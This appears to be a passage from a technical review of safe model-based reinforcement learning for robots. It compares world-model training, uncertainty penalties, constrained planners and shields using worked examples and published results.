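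This rule gives rare successes a large advantage, even when they are false. If the model wrongly shows the robot succeeding in one rollout out of 16 and correctly shows it failing in the rest, the false success has an advantage of 3.9. The policy then becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that the model got wrong.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, treat such errors as the central problem. In one example, the model shows a successful grasp where the real robot fails. They first train the video model on 1,500 real episodes from the original policy and improve the policy inside it. Partway through training, they correct the model by retraining it with 1,000 episodes from the improved policy. They also start some imagined rollouts from recorded states close to where the policy tends to fail, so the model doesn't have to generate a long and increasingly unreliable lead-up.

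With the same 2,500 real episodes per group of tasks, WoVR raised average success from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent, while WMPO reached 50.9 per cent. On the group with the longest tasks, WoVR raised success from 13.8 to 35.8 per cent, while WMPO brought no improvement. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on how far the resulting policy falls short in the real environment.

The two methods use rollouts of different lengths. Zhu and colleagues generate complete attempts, because it is hard to score a short clip fairly and a policy can exploit a bad score. Jiang and colleagues use shorter rollouts because they think accumulated errors are the greater danger. Shorter rollouts did better on long tasks, but WoVR also retrains its model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

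Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR+*, provide more direct evidence that length matters. They compared several video models, and every model's predictions got worse over 200 frames. For long tasks, they restart at each stage. If a task has four stages and the robot completes each with probability 0.7, only 34 per cent of full attempts reach the last stage, and those that do have passed through three stages of generated video. Starting a quarter of the rollouts at each stage, from recorded states, gives all four equal practice. On a real four-stage phone-packaging task, success rose from 30 to 75 per cent.

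Zhou and colleagues also changed how the policy explores. Their robot plans a short sequence of target positions at a time. Adding separate random noise to each target makes the arm jitter, and the model predicts jittery movement poorly. They instead add the same noise to the whole sequence, which keeps the movement smooth without reducing exploration.

A safe agent could use similar restarts to practise near obstacles, but only if its recordings include states close to them. Recordings of careful behaviour may not include these states, and the model would then have to predict the approach to the obstacle as well as the collision.

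### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* adds a safety cost to this kind of training. The video model generates each imagined rollout eight frames at a time, and two smaller networks evaluate it. A success classifier checks every predicted frame, and a contact predictor estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the next eight steps. The contact predictor uses the video model's current latent state and the planned movements, so it doesn't depend on the eight frames about to be generated.

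For each group of four tasks, the model and the contact predictor learned from 1,500 simulated episodes, half of which contained collisions. The policy then trained without collecting any more unsafe data. Training one policy with SafeVLA, a model-free method that also uses a constraint, took 4,282 unsafe episodes.

SafeDojo's policy update is a constrained form of GRPO. It generates 16 rollouts from the same state, computes separate advantages for reward and cost, and combines them:

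A = A_reward − λ · A_cost

A rollout's reward is its average success score. Its cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief collision doesn't disappear in the average over a long rollout. After each batch, λ changes by 0.05 times the difference between the average imagined cost and the budget of 0.2.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps the cost advantages the same even if the contact predictor underestimates every cost by 30 per cent. But λ depends on the unscaled cost, so it still ends up too low. The scaling also gives a group whose costs range from 0.01 to 0.02 advantages as large as those of a group whose costs range from 0.1 to 0.2, although the differences in the first group may be mostly noise.

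A rollout with three steps of certain contact and no other risk has a cost of 3/16, or 0.19, which is within the budget. A policy therefore satisfies the constraint even if it touches an obstacle for three steps in every episode.

On one task, the average imagined cost of the selected policy was 0.101, about half the budget. In the simulator, the policy trained for that task collided in 28 per cent of episodes, with an average of 8.7 contact steps per episode, or about 31 per colliding episode. If most of those collisions lasted at least 16 steps, the real cost was close to 0.28, which is over the budget. An imagined cost of 0.101 would still lower λ. *SafeDojo* states that the imagined figure doesn't establish that the constraint holds in deployment. Updating λ from real episodes would address this directly, but would involve some real collisions.

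The main tests involved 16 tabletop tasks with an obstacle near the target object (level 1) and 16 with an obstacle further along the robot's path (level 2). All methods started from the same policy and trained only on level 1. AEGIS is a safety filter that corrects the original policy's actions without retraining it. "Safe success" means completing the task without a collision:

| Method | Task success, level 1 | Safe success, level 1 | Episodes without collision, level 1 | Safe success, level 2 |
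|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% | 43.4% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% | 30.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% | 49.5% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 64.4% | 46.1% |
| WoVR | 50.6% | 37.6% | 59.5% | 44.0% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% | 49.6% |

On level 1, SafeDojo's safe success rate was 53.25 per cent, compared with 45.00 per cent for SafeVLA, the best of the other methods. Most of this lead comes from completing more tasks, since the two methods avoided collisions at almost the same rate. AEGIS had far fewer collisions than either but often prevented the robot from finishing its task.

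Training for reward alone did not make the robot much safer. WMPO raised task success by more than 8 percentage points but left the collision rate almost unchanged. WoVR did worse than the original policy on both measures, but it trained one policy for each group of four tasks, while WMPO and SafeDojo trained one for each task. This difference may also explain why WoVR did worse than WMPO here after beating it in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

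On level 2, SafeDojo and SafeVLA had nearly equal success rates, at 49.62 and 49.50 per cent. The success rates for individual tasks are all multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests 50 episodes per task. The gap would then be one episode out of 800. SafeDojo also collided in slightly more episodes, 26 per cent compared with 24 per cent. Its advantage near familiar obstacle positions therefore largely disappeared when the obstacles moved. One would expect this if the contact predictor is most accurate for layouts like those in its training data.

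On held-out data generated by the video model, the contact predictor scored a randomly chosen contact step higher than a randomly chosen safe step 91 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the group of tasks. But this measures only how well the predictor ranks steps, while λ depends on the size of the predicted probabilities.

*SafeDojo* also tested variations of the method on a single task:

| Variation | Task success | Safe success |
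|---|---|---|
| λ starts at 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| λ starts at 0.2 (used in the main tests) | 74% | 58% |
| λ starts at 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| λ starts at 0.6 | 36% | 26% |
| λ fixed | 68% | 46% |
| No success classifier, λ starts at 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

With λ starting at 0.3, removing the contact predictor lowered safe success from 48 to 38 per cent. The starting value of λ had a larger effect. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and when the imagined cost is 0.1 away from the budget, each update changes λ by 0.005. λ therefore acts more like a fixed penalty that the designer has to tune than like a penalty that adjusts itself. Adapting λ raised safe success by only 2 percentage points compared with keeping it fixed, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 50 episodes.

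Adding the generated upcoming frames to the contact predictor's input barely changed safe success (50 per cent against 48), and using those frames alone reduced it to 36 per cent. Errors in the generated video probably offset much of the benefit of looking ahead.

The methods differed most clearly on real robot arms. Each method attempted each of five tasks ten times, with a box in the way. WoVR completed 66 per cent of the attempts but only 22 per cent without touching the box, and WMPO completed 52 per cent but only 18 per cent safely. SafeDojo completed 76 per cent, and 70 per cent safely, compared with 36 per cent for SafeVLA. SafeDojo's video model had adapted to the real robot with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so all its examples of collisions came from simulation. Ten attempts are too few to rank the methods on any one task, but over all 50 the gap in safe completions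 is too large to be explained by chance.

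## Allowing for errors in the model

Most of the methods so far treat a predicted cost the same way whether the training data contain thousands of similar steps or none. Zanger and colleagues end rollouts early when the networks in an ensemble disagree, but they don't raise the predicted cost of the steps they keep. A *pessimistic* agent assumes the true cost is higher than predicted wherever the model is uncertain. This protects the agent only if the uncertainty estimate is large wherever the model is wrong.

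### A penalty for uncertainty

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step. Their method, CAP, maximises predicted return subject to

E[Σ γᵗ (c(s, a) + κ · u(s, a))] ≤ d

Here u(s, a) is the uncertainty about what follows action a in state s, and κ sets the degree of caution. If the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's error at every step, any policy that meets this constraint in the model also stays within the original budget in reality.

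For environments with a finite table of states, Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty exists. It uses

u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8n) · ln(4|S||A| / δ) )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n is how often the agent has tried a in s, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With 64 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, u is about √(79/n). It bounds an error that can never exceed 1, so it conveys nothing until the agent has tried an action about 80 times in a state. Reducing u to 0.1 takes almost 8,000 tries. In a grid world of this size, the agent of Ma and colleagues collected only about 59 samples per state and action on average.

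They concede that the theoretical penalty can be so large that no policy meets the constraint. In practice, they use a simpler uncertainty measure and adjust κ after each real episode:

κ ← max(0, κ + α(J_c − d))

In their HalfCheetah task, the cost is the robot's speed, the limit is 152, κ starts at 1 and α is 0.1. Suppose an episode costs 160. Then κ rises to 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.8, which changes how the agent judges two possible gaits:

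| Gait | Predicted cost | Total uncertainty | Penalised cost, κ = 1 | Penalised cost, κ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 140 | 10 | 150 | 158 |
| Slow | 130 | 5 | 135 | 139 |

The fast gait now exceeds the limit, so the robot switches to the slow one. If the next episode has a cost of 140, κ falls to 0.6 and the fast gait becomes acceptable again. The published settings also list Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, so κ probably changed more gradually in the experiments.

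Ma and colleagues compared this rule with fixed values of κ over about 100 episodes:

| κ | Return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |

A fixed κ of 1 was slightly safer than the adaptive version, but the adaptive version earned a third more return. Adapting κ helped here mainly by avoiding unnecessary caution. FOCOPS, a model-free method, needed ten times as many steps to reach a similar return and exceeded the limit in 203 episodes.

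When the budget is zero, this benefit disappears because κ, like a Lagrange multiplier, can only rise. In a car-racing task where the car must never skid, the car skidded in 93 of about 200 episodes with CAP. Fixing κ at 1 reduced this to 30 episodes, but the car made little progress along the track.

### Judging cost by the worst of several models

An agent can also plan for several models that fit its data. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, do this by estimating a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the model's weights given the data. Their agent, LAMBDA, approximates it by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to the weights that the model passes through during training. It then repeats the following steps:

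1. Draw five models from the posterior.
2. Run the current policy in each model from the same starting state.
3. Estimate the return and the total cost in each model with the help of critics.
4. Keep the highest return and the highest cost, even if they come from different models.
5. Update the policy by differentiating through the model, using an augmented Lagrangian to bring the highest cost within budget.

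Suppose the five models predict returns of 10, 12, 9, 14 and 11, and costs of 18, 22, 15, 20 and 28. The average cost is 20.6, which is within a budget of 25. LAMBDA instead uses the highest cost, 28, which is over budget, so the update makes the policy more careful. It also uses the highest return, 14, which encourages the agent to try behaviour that might turn out well.

Taking the highest of five models' cost estimates leaves a limited margin for error. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the highest estimate averages 5.8 above the true cost. If a shared error also lowers all five estimates by 10, the highest averages about 4 below the true cost.

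LAMBDA trained on six Safety Gym tasks using camera images and was the only agent to meet the limit of 25 in all of them. CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian each exceeded it in at least one task, although they trained for at least five times as many steps. In one task LAMBDA failed to push a box to its goal, which As and colleagues attribute to the robot's restricted view. LAMBDA's cost rate during training was similar to the baselines', so its total cost was lower mainly because it needed fewer steps. Averaging over the sampled models instead of using the highest estimates produced policies that were less safe and earned less reward.

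*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) introduces CERL, a method meant to keep the agent safe during training as well. CERL trains an ensemble of world models and applies a log barrier to the highest cost they predict. Suppose the budget is 25, the barrier strength μ is 1, and five models predict costs of 17, 19, 20, 22 and 24. Using the highest prediction gives cost a weight of 1/(25 − 24) = 1, whereas using the average would give it only 0.22. If new data narrow the predictions to between 19 and 21, the weight falls to 0.25. Reducing uncertainty therefore lets the agent pursue more reward even if the average prediction hardly changes.

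On three Safety Gym tasks, CERL stayed within the cost budget throughout training, while LAMBDA and CPO took about 1.5 million steps to come within it. LAMBDA earned slightly more reward than CERL on one task. The barrier method is guaranteed to keep the policy within budget only if the starting policy is safe, the costs vary smoothly and the gradient estimates are unbiased. But As and colleagues acknowledge that they can't realistically meet these conditions.

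### ActSafe and exploration within a safe set

A pessimistic agent that only pursues reward may never collect the data that would show that a better route is safe. Suppose a robot's model predicts a cost of 15 for a corridor, but the cost could plausibly be as high as 27. The robot stays out because its budget is 25. If practice on similar floors nearby lowers the highest plausible cost to 24, the robot can enter.

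*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) trains the agent in two phases. In the first, the agent ignores reward and runs the policy that leads through the states where the model is most uncertain, choosing only among policies whose worst plausible cost is within budget. In the second, it maximises reward under the same constraint.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within budget. The proof assumes that:

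- the agent starts with at least one safe policy
- a small change in state or action causes at most a proportionally small change in the next state and the cost, and all policies are continuous
- random disturbances are independent and normally distributed, with constant variance
- the dynamics belong to a class of functions of limited complexity, which the designer has to choose correctly.

Under these assumptions, a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts both a value and its uncertainty, gives error ranges that contain the true dynamics everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ. The rest of the proof is by induction:

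1. The starting policies are safe.
2. Let π′ be any policy already in the safe set. The true dynamics are among the plausible ones, so the worst plausible cost of π′ is at least its true cost.
3. A new policy π enters the set only if the worst plausible cost of π′ plus D(π, π′) is at most d. D is an upper limit on how much more π can cost than π′, so the true cost of π is also at most d.

D is extremely strict because it accounts for the possibility that a small change in an action could affect the whole rest of the episode. For example, suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, the maximum cost is 1 per step, the proportionality constants are 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the worst plausible cost of π′ is 5 below the budget, a new policy can differ from π′ by at most 0.0000005 in each action. The number of exploration episodes in the theorem also grows at least as fast as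 the sixth power of episode length. The practical version therefore checks each new policy's worst plausible cost directly.

More recent theory still needs similar assumptions. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves safety for individual states, but it assumes a starting set of safe states, a limit on how quickly safety can change between states, and error bounds that contain the true values.

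With Gaussian processes, ActSafe explored simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks without incurring any safety cost. A version without pessimism incurred safety costs but learned to earn more reward. For camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of neural networks and an uncertainty penalty with a hand-set weight. Networks with random initial weights can't keep an agent safe from the first step, so each agent first collects 200,000 steps without a safety requirement. After that, ActSafe had far fewer violations than LAMBDA and earned slightly less reward. A designer would have to run this first stage in a simulator or a supervised test area.

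As and colleagues also replaced ActSafe's log barrier with an augmented Lagrangian. This version broke the constraint during training despite having the same initial data, which suggests that the barrier contributed to CERL's safety too.

A constraint can speed up exploration. In a cart-pole task with rare rewards, an unconstrained explorer needed 1.25 million steps to learn enough about the dynamics, while ActSafe needed 1 million because it had a smaller region to explore. In Jayant and Bhatnagar's task, however, the model improved faster without a constraint. Restricting exploration probably helps when the states that matter for the task lie inside the safe region.

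In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) argue that ignoring reward for a whole phase wastes exploration and lets the agent perform arbitrarily badly in the meantime. Their method, SOOPER, adds a bonus for uncertainty to the ordinary reward and switches to a known safe policy when the predicted cost gets too high. On a real remote-controlled race car, it roughly doubled the return of the starting policy and met the constraint throughout five training runs.

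### Learning from recordings first

Recordings can supply the initial data without any new risk. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *FOSP*, train a world model and a policy on a fixed dataset, then fine-tune both through real interaction. During the first stage, the policy mainly learns to imitate recorded actions, and each action has the weight

w = (1 − p) · exp(β · A) + p · exp(−β · A_c)

Here p is the estimated probability of a violation from the current state, A and A_c are the reward and cost advantages, and β is 10. Suppose an action has an advantage of 0.1 for both reward and cost. Its weight is 2.5 in a state where p is 0.1, but 0.6 where p is 0.9. The policy therefore tends to copy the action when a violation is unlikely and avoid it when one is likely.

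For fine-tuning, FOSP freezes this policy and trains a second one. At each step, both propose an action, and the agent chooses between them at random, with a higher probability for the action with the better balance of estimated reward and cost. This way, the old policy can guide the agent while the new one is still unreliable.

On level 2 of the Goal task, fine-tuning raised FOSP's reward from 8.1 to 13.5 and cut its cost from 7.5 to 0.23. SafeDreamer started from a reward of 3.6 but reached 12.7 with a cost of 0.3, so most of FOSP's lead was in the policy it learned from recordings. That policy was too aggressive when the recordings were mostly safe and too cautious when they were mostly unsafe, which Cao and colleagues attribute to poor cost predictions. Recording only careful behaviour could therefore produce a dangerous policy.

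They also tested FOSP on a real robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. The arm learned from 200 recorded attempts, 50 of which included a collision. It then faced three unfamiliar tasks that changed the obstacles' shape, the target's shape or the number of obstacles, with 20 tests per task:

| Task | Success before | Success after | Collisions before | Collisions during fine-tuning | Collisions after |
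|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 65% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Collisions fell from 32 of 60 tests to 14 of 60, too large a drop to be chance, but the arm still hit an obstacle in almost a quarter of the final tests. Cao and colleagues write elsewhere that FOSP can learn these tasks with zero violations, which their figures contradict. FOSP has no penalty for uncertainty, so an unfamiliar obstacle doesn't automatically make the arm more careful.

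### When pessimism fails

Removing the pessimism made CAP, LAMBDA and ActSafe less safe in their tests. This is good evidence that pessimism helps when the model lacks data and the uncertainty estimate reflects that. Errors that the estimate doesn't reflect are much harder to handle.

In the earlier example of five networks that predict the distance to a danger zone, ice in a familiar place caused an error of about 28 standard deviations. In the unfamiliar place, where the networks disagreed more, a safety margin of that many standard deviations would be 8 metres and the robot could hardly move, so no single multiplier on uncertainty works well in both places.

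CAP is the only one of these methods that uses real costs to adjust how pessimistic it is. If the robot keeps skidding, κ rises, but this mainly makes the robot avoid unfamiliar places. A higher κ does little to prevent skidding on the ice if the networks are confident there. CAP's HalfCheetah version has another weakness, because it measures uncertainty by the largest spread that any network predicts for its own output. This doesn't measure disagreement between the networks, and a network can predict a narrow spread where it has no data.

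LAMBDA and CERL assume that the true dynamics are among their sampled models, which the CERL paper acknowledges is hard to verify. ActSafe derives from its assumptions that a Gaussian process's error ranges contain the true dynamics, while SOOPER's guarantee assumes directly that its model's ranges do. For neural networks, both papers point to methods that recalibrate error ranges on data. Recalibration can correct ranges that are generally too narrow, but it gives little protection against a hazard unlike anything in those data.

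Networks that share components are more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues warn that shared data and representations can cause parts of a system to fail together. In SOOPER's camera version, for example, the dynamics model gets its input from a single pretrained image encoder. If this encoder leaves out an obstacle, every network in the ensemble receives the same incomplete description. A separate distance sensor might still detect the obstacle.

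One ActSafe experiment comes close to testing a shared error. The agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment, then continued in another with different motor and floor settings. Without pessimism and the log barrier, it didn't always stay safe after the switch. The full method did better, but this shows only that its margin was large enough for those changes.

Pessimism can also prevent the agent from gathering the data that would make it less pessimistic. With κ = 10, the HalfCheetah stayed safe because it hardly learned to run. CAP's adaptive rule counters this by lowering κ after episodes whose cost is below the budget, which cannot happen when the budget is zero. LAMBDA's optimism about reward encourages the agent to try uncertain routes, but its cost constraint can still rule them out. CERL leaves expanding the safe set to other work, while ActSafe and SOOPER deliberately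 direct the agent to uncertain states.

Even deliberate exploration works only if data from permitted places help the agent learn about forbidden ones. A robot can learn about a corridor by driving on similar floors, but not about an icy yard if it has never driven on ice. For this reason, ActSafe's theorem guarantees near-optimal reward only among policies that the agent can reach by expanding its starting set. For the yard, the designer would need to supply simulator data, recordings or supervised trials.

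### Value targets, policy gradients and planners

The same uncertainty estimate affects an agent differently depending on where the designer uses it. SOOPER puts it into the *value target* of a cost critic:

y = c + κu + γ · Q_c(s′, a′)

Bootstrapping adds up the penalties of all later steps, so the agent can anticipate unfamiliar states well before it reaches them. A deep Q-learning agent could use such a critic to rule out actions, much as the Bellmin operator lowers their reward values. However, the critic needs retraining whenever new data reduce the uncertainty.

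SOOPER's proof can also require a very large weight, up to 9,900 with 16 state variables, a maximum cost of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and error ranges of two standard deviations. A single step with an uncertainty of 0.01 would then add 99 to the estimate, which is almost the highest possible discounted cost.

LAMBDA and CERL compute the *policy gradient* for reducing cost using only the model that predicts the highest cost. If a different model predicts the highest cost in the next batch, the update can change direction abruptly. The trained policy acts cautiously without running several models, but it can't become more cautious when the models start to disagree during deployment unless the designer adds a separate check.

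CAP's *planner* applies the penalty while choosing each action. For HalfCheetah, it samples 500 sequences of 30 actions in each of five rounds and adds κu to their predicted costs. A change in κ or in the uncertainty therefore affects the next action. But the search may find a sequence whose predicted cost and uncertainty are both too low, and it does not account for harm after the 30th step. When the LAMBDA researchers used a similar planner with their own world model, it did considerably worse than the trained policy. They attribute this to the planner's short horizon, since it had no critic to estimate later rewards and costs.

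## Checking actions with the model at decision time

Planners newer than the one tested with LAMBDA use critics to estimate what happens after their last predicted step. Several other agents use the model only to check actions that a trained policy proposes. Checking actions at decision time lets the robot respond to what its sensors currently detect, such as an obstacle that has just moved.

### The constrained cross-entropy method

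The *cross-entropy method* is a common way to search for a good sequence of actions. It samples sequences at random, keeps the best ones and samples again near them. Wen and Topcu's constrained version (2018) also screens the sequences for cost. As Huang and colleagues use it in SafeDreamer, each decision takes these steps:

1. Start with a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, for each action in the sequence.
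2. Sample several hundred sequences from these curves.
3. Run each sequence in the world model and estimate its return and cost.
4. Discard the sequences whose cost is over the limit.
5. Among the rest, keep those with the highest return, the *elites*.
6. Set the mean and spread of each curve to those of the elites, and repeat from step 2.
7. After a fixed number of rounds, sample one sequence from the final curves, carry out its first action and plan again.

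Suppose a robot has a danger zone straight ahead, and each sequence is a single steering angle that the robot holds throughout. With a cost limit of 1 and two elites, one round might go like this:

| Steering angle | Predicted return | Predicted cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° left | 2 | 0 | safe |
| 10° left | 3 | 0 | safe |
| 0° | 9 | 4 | over the limit |
| 5° right | 8 | 3 | over the limit |
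| 15° right | 6 | 0 | elite |
| 25° right | 4 | 0 | elite |

The next round samples around 20° right with a spread of 5°, so the robot will probably pass the zone on that side.

If the return for 10° left had been 5, the elites would have been 10° left and 15° right. Their mean is 2.5° right, which leads into the zone. Later rounds can correct this because they discard sequences that enter the zone. But the planner doesn't check the sequence it samples at the end, so if the curves are still wide, the robot may take an unsafe action.

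In a dangerous state, very few sampled action sequences may meet the cost limit. If fewer than a set number do, the planner ignores reward for that round and selects as elites the sequences with the lowest predicted cost, whether or not they meet the limit. This moves the search towards safer actions, much as a recovery step in CPO moves a policy towards lower cost. In an irrecoverable state, the planner can look for a sequence with a lower cost but cannot avoid a violation.

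### SafeDreamer's planners and its trained policy

SafeDreamer samples 500 sequences of 15 steps in each of six rounds, so one decision takes about 45,000 model predictions. To compare a short plan with a limit on the whole episode, it divides the plan's predicted cost by 15 and multiplies by the episode length. With a limit of 2 and a 1,000-step episode, one step that is certain to be unsafe counts as 67, and a plan passes only if its total predicted cost is below 0.03. For camera images, Huang and colleagues kept the limit above zero because their cost predictor can give a small positive cost even in a safe state, so no plan would pass a limit of zero.

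SafeDreamer has three variants:

- **OSRP** plans as described and ranks the safe sequences by return.
- **OSRP-Lag** ranks the safe sequences by return minus λ times their long-term cost, which includes a cost critic's estimate. A PID controller adjusts λ using the cost of real episodes.
- **BSRP-Lag** doesn't plan when it acts. It trains a policy on imagined 15-step rollouts with an augmented Lagrangian, and the policy then acts alone.

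OSRP-Lag can take account of hazards beyond the 15th step, which OSRP's cost screen misses. Even a perfect model doesn't solve this problem. Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the real simulator as its model but had no critic, and it struggled to stay safe in the Button task, where obstacles move. (It also compared only 150 sequences at a time.)

On five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA at 94.3 per cent lower cost. BSRP-Lag is the SafeDreamer variant that doesn't plan when acting, so the result is evidence for training in imagination rather than for planning. The constraint method may explain only part of the difference in cost, because Huang and colleagues reran LAMBDA with a cost limit of 2 instead of its usual 25, and SafeDreamer builds on a newer version of Dreamer.

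In a car-racing task like the one where CAP kept skidding, BSRP-Lag had a cost of 0.04 per episode, compared with 580 for Dreamer without a constraint, with almost the same reward. On a simulated Formula One track, BSRP-Lag reduced cost from 56 to 0.43, but its reward fell by about a fifth.

Planning and the trained policy had different strengths. In the Button task, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag, possibly because it could predict the obstacles' movements again at each step. In the Push task, the robot is quickest when it wedges its head into a gap in the box. BSRP-Lag learned to do this, but both planners had difficulty finding it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the action sequences they planned were too short and too few.

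The planners' published settings suggest another possible reason. SafeDreamer samples action sequences at random and can add sequences from a policy trained for reward, but it adds none when the inputs are camera images. The planner then has to find a manoeuvre again at every decision, whereas a trained policy can refine it over millions of imagined steps.

The low costs also need checking against task success. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* reports that SafeDreamer never succeeded on three longer tasks. In one maze, its cost was 13 against a limit of 25, mainly because the robot stood still.

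### Switching between a plan and a policy

A planner and a trained policy can select different next actions, and either may be right. Latyshev and colleagues' agent, SPOWL, trains a safe policy and plans only three steps ahead, using critics to estimate what follows. It chooses an action in two stages.

In the first stage, the planner runs the policy several times in the world model and averages the return and cost of these rollouts. It keeps only sequences with at least the average return and at most the average cost. If none qualifies, it uses the policy's own sequences as elites.

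In the second stage, the agent uses the critics to compare the first action of the plan with the policy's action. It carries out the planned action only if that action's estimated return is at least as high and its estimated cost is no higher. Otherwise it follows the policy.

Suppose the policy's rollouts have an average return of 10 and an average cost of 3. The first stage treats three candidates as follows:

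| Candidate | Return | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 2.5 | keep |
| B | 15 | 3.5 | discard, because it costs more |
| C | 9 | 0 | discard, because it earns less |

A weakness of this rule is that the planner discards candidate C, which would avoid all the predicted harm for slightly less reward. The thresholds are also relative to the policy, so if the policy's cost were 30, a plan with a cost of 29 would qualify. Safety therefore depends heavily on the policy, and Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur early in training.

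The planner uses relative thresholds because fixed ones failed. When it included the cost critic's long-term estimate, early estimates were high because the policy was still unsafe. Few action sequences met the fixed threshold, so the agent explored little, and its performance improved only once the estimates fell below the threshold. Low thresholds stopped learning almost entirely, while higher ones sharply increased violations.

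Counting only the predicted cost of the next three steps caused the opposite problem. Early cost predictions were too low, so action sequences passed the check easily. A threshold of 1 per three steps could allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. Much smaller thresholds kept the agent safe but greatly reduced its reward.

Latyshev and colleagues also compared SPOWL with versions that only planned or only followed the policy. Planning alone did well with the Point robot in the Goal task, whose dynamics are easy to learn. With the four-legged Doggo robot, the policy alone improved faster, and planning caught up only near the end of training. SPOWL, which combines the two, usually earned the most reward, and more than 60 per cent of its actions came from plans.

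SPOWL's results on the Push task contrast with SafeDreamer's. Planning helped SPOWL prevent hazardous situations, and combining it with the policy worked much better than using either alone. SPOWL's planner starts with sequences from a trained policy, which probably helps it find manoeuvres that random sampling misses. It may also matter that SPOWL uses lidar while SafeDreamer uses camera images.

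The switch reduces the risk from errors that affect only the model, but it can't detect a hazard that the cost critics miss. Both actions would then appear to have no cost, and the agent would take the planned action if its estimated return were higher. The comparison may also favour the plan, since the same critics helped select it from many candidates.

### Shields that simulate what comes next

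A shield lets the policy choose actions and intervenes only when the predicted risk is too high. Classical shields offer strong guarantees but need a reliable description of how the system behaves in situations that matter for safety. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces that description with a learned world model.

The shield simulates the proposed action 512 times, with the task policy choosing the remaining actions in each 15-step rollout. Two safety critics extend the look-ahead to 30 steps, and the shield uses the lower of their estimates to avoid being too cautious. It accepts the action if at least 99 per cent of the rollouts appear safe, so at most 5 of the 512 can contain a violation. Otherwise, a backup policy that minimises cost takes over. Using the lower estimate carries the risk that SPOWL's tests revealed,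 because both critics must detect a danger before the shield responds to it.

The designers wanted a violation probability of at most 10 per cent and added a margin of 9 percentage points for errors in the estimate. With m rollouts, the estimate stays within ε of the true probability with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

and if the model's error at each step is at most ε/n, where n is the number of steps. With ε = 0.09 and 512 rollouts, the guarantee holds with a probability of only about 75 per cent. For a 30-step look-ahead, the error in the model's transition probabilities also has to stay below 0.003 in every state. With the true dynamics, the same number of rollouts would give a probability of 99.95 per cent.

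The 10 per cent limit applies to each look-ahead, not to a whole episode. If the risk were exactly 10 per cent in every 30-step period, the agent would complete 990 steps without a violation only about 3 per cent of the time.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield with Dreamer on five Atari games with safety rules, such as not crashing a car. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with these numbers of violations:

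| Game | No constraint | Augmented Lagrangian | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shielded agent had the fewest violations in every game, but each agent trained only once per game. In Enduro, Rainbow, a value-based agent with no safety method, had only 108,000 violations. The best score in Seaquest rose from 4,860 to 145,550 with the shield, probably because its safety rules, such as not running out of oxygen, are also good tactics. The shielded agent still commits many violations, partly because the model, critics and backup policy start untrained and offer few guarantees early on.

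### Checking whether a backup policy can still recover

Simulating the task policy can make a shield too cautious. Suppose the car from the braking example is 10 units from the obstacle at speed 3, and its policy never brakes. A shield that simulates this policy predicts a crash and takes over immediately, although the car could safely keep its speed for two more steps and then brake.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy. This shield lets the car keep its speed at distances 10 and 7. At distance 4 it intervenes, because another step at speed 3 would make the crash unavoidable. The agent has more freedom, but the margin for error is much smaller. If the model fails to predict ice on the road, the car may already be unable to stop when the shield takes over.

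RECREG also limits the risk over a whole episode. At step t, the shield accepts an action only if the probability of an eventual violation under the backup policy is below εₜ. These limits must add up to at most ε. If the checks are exact and the backup policy is safe enough at the start, the probability of any violation is at most ε, whatever the task policy proposes.

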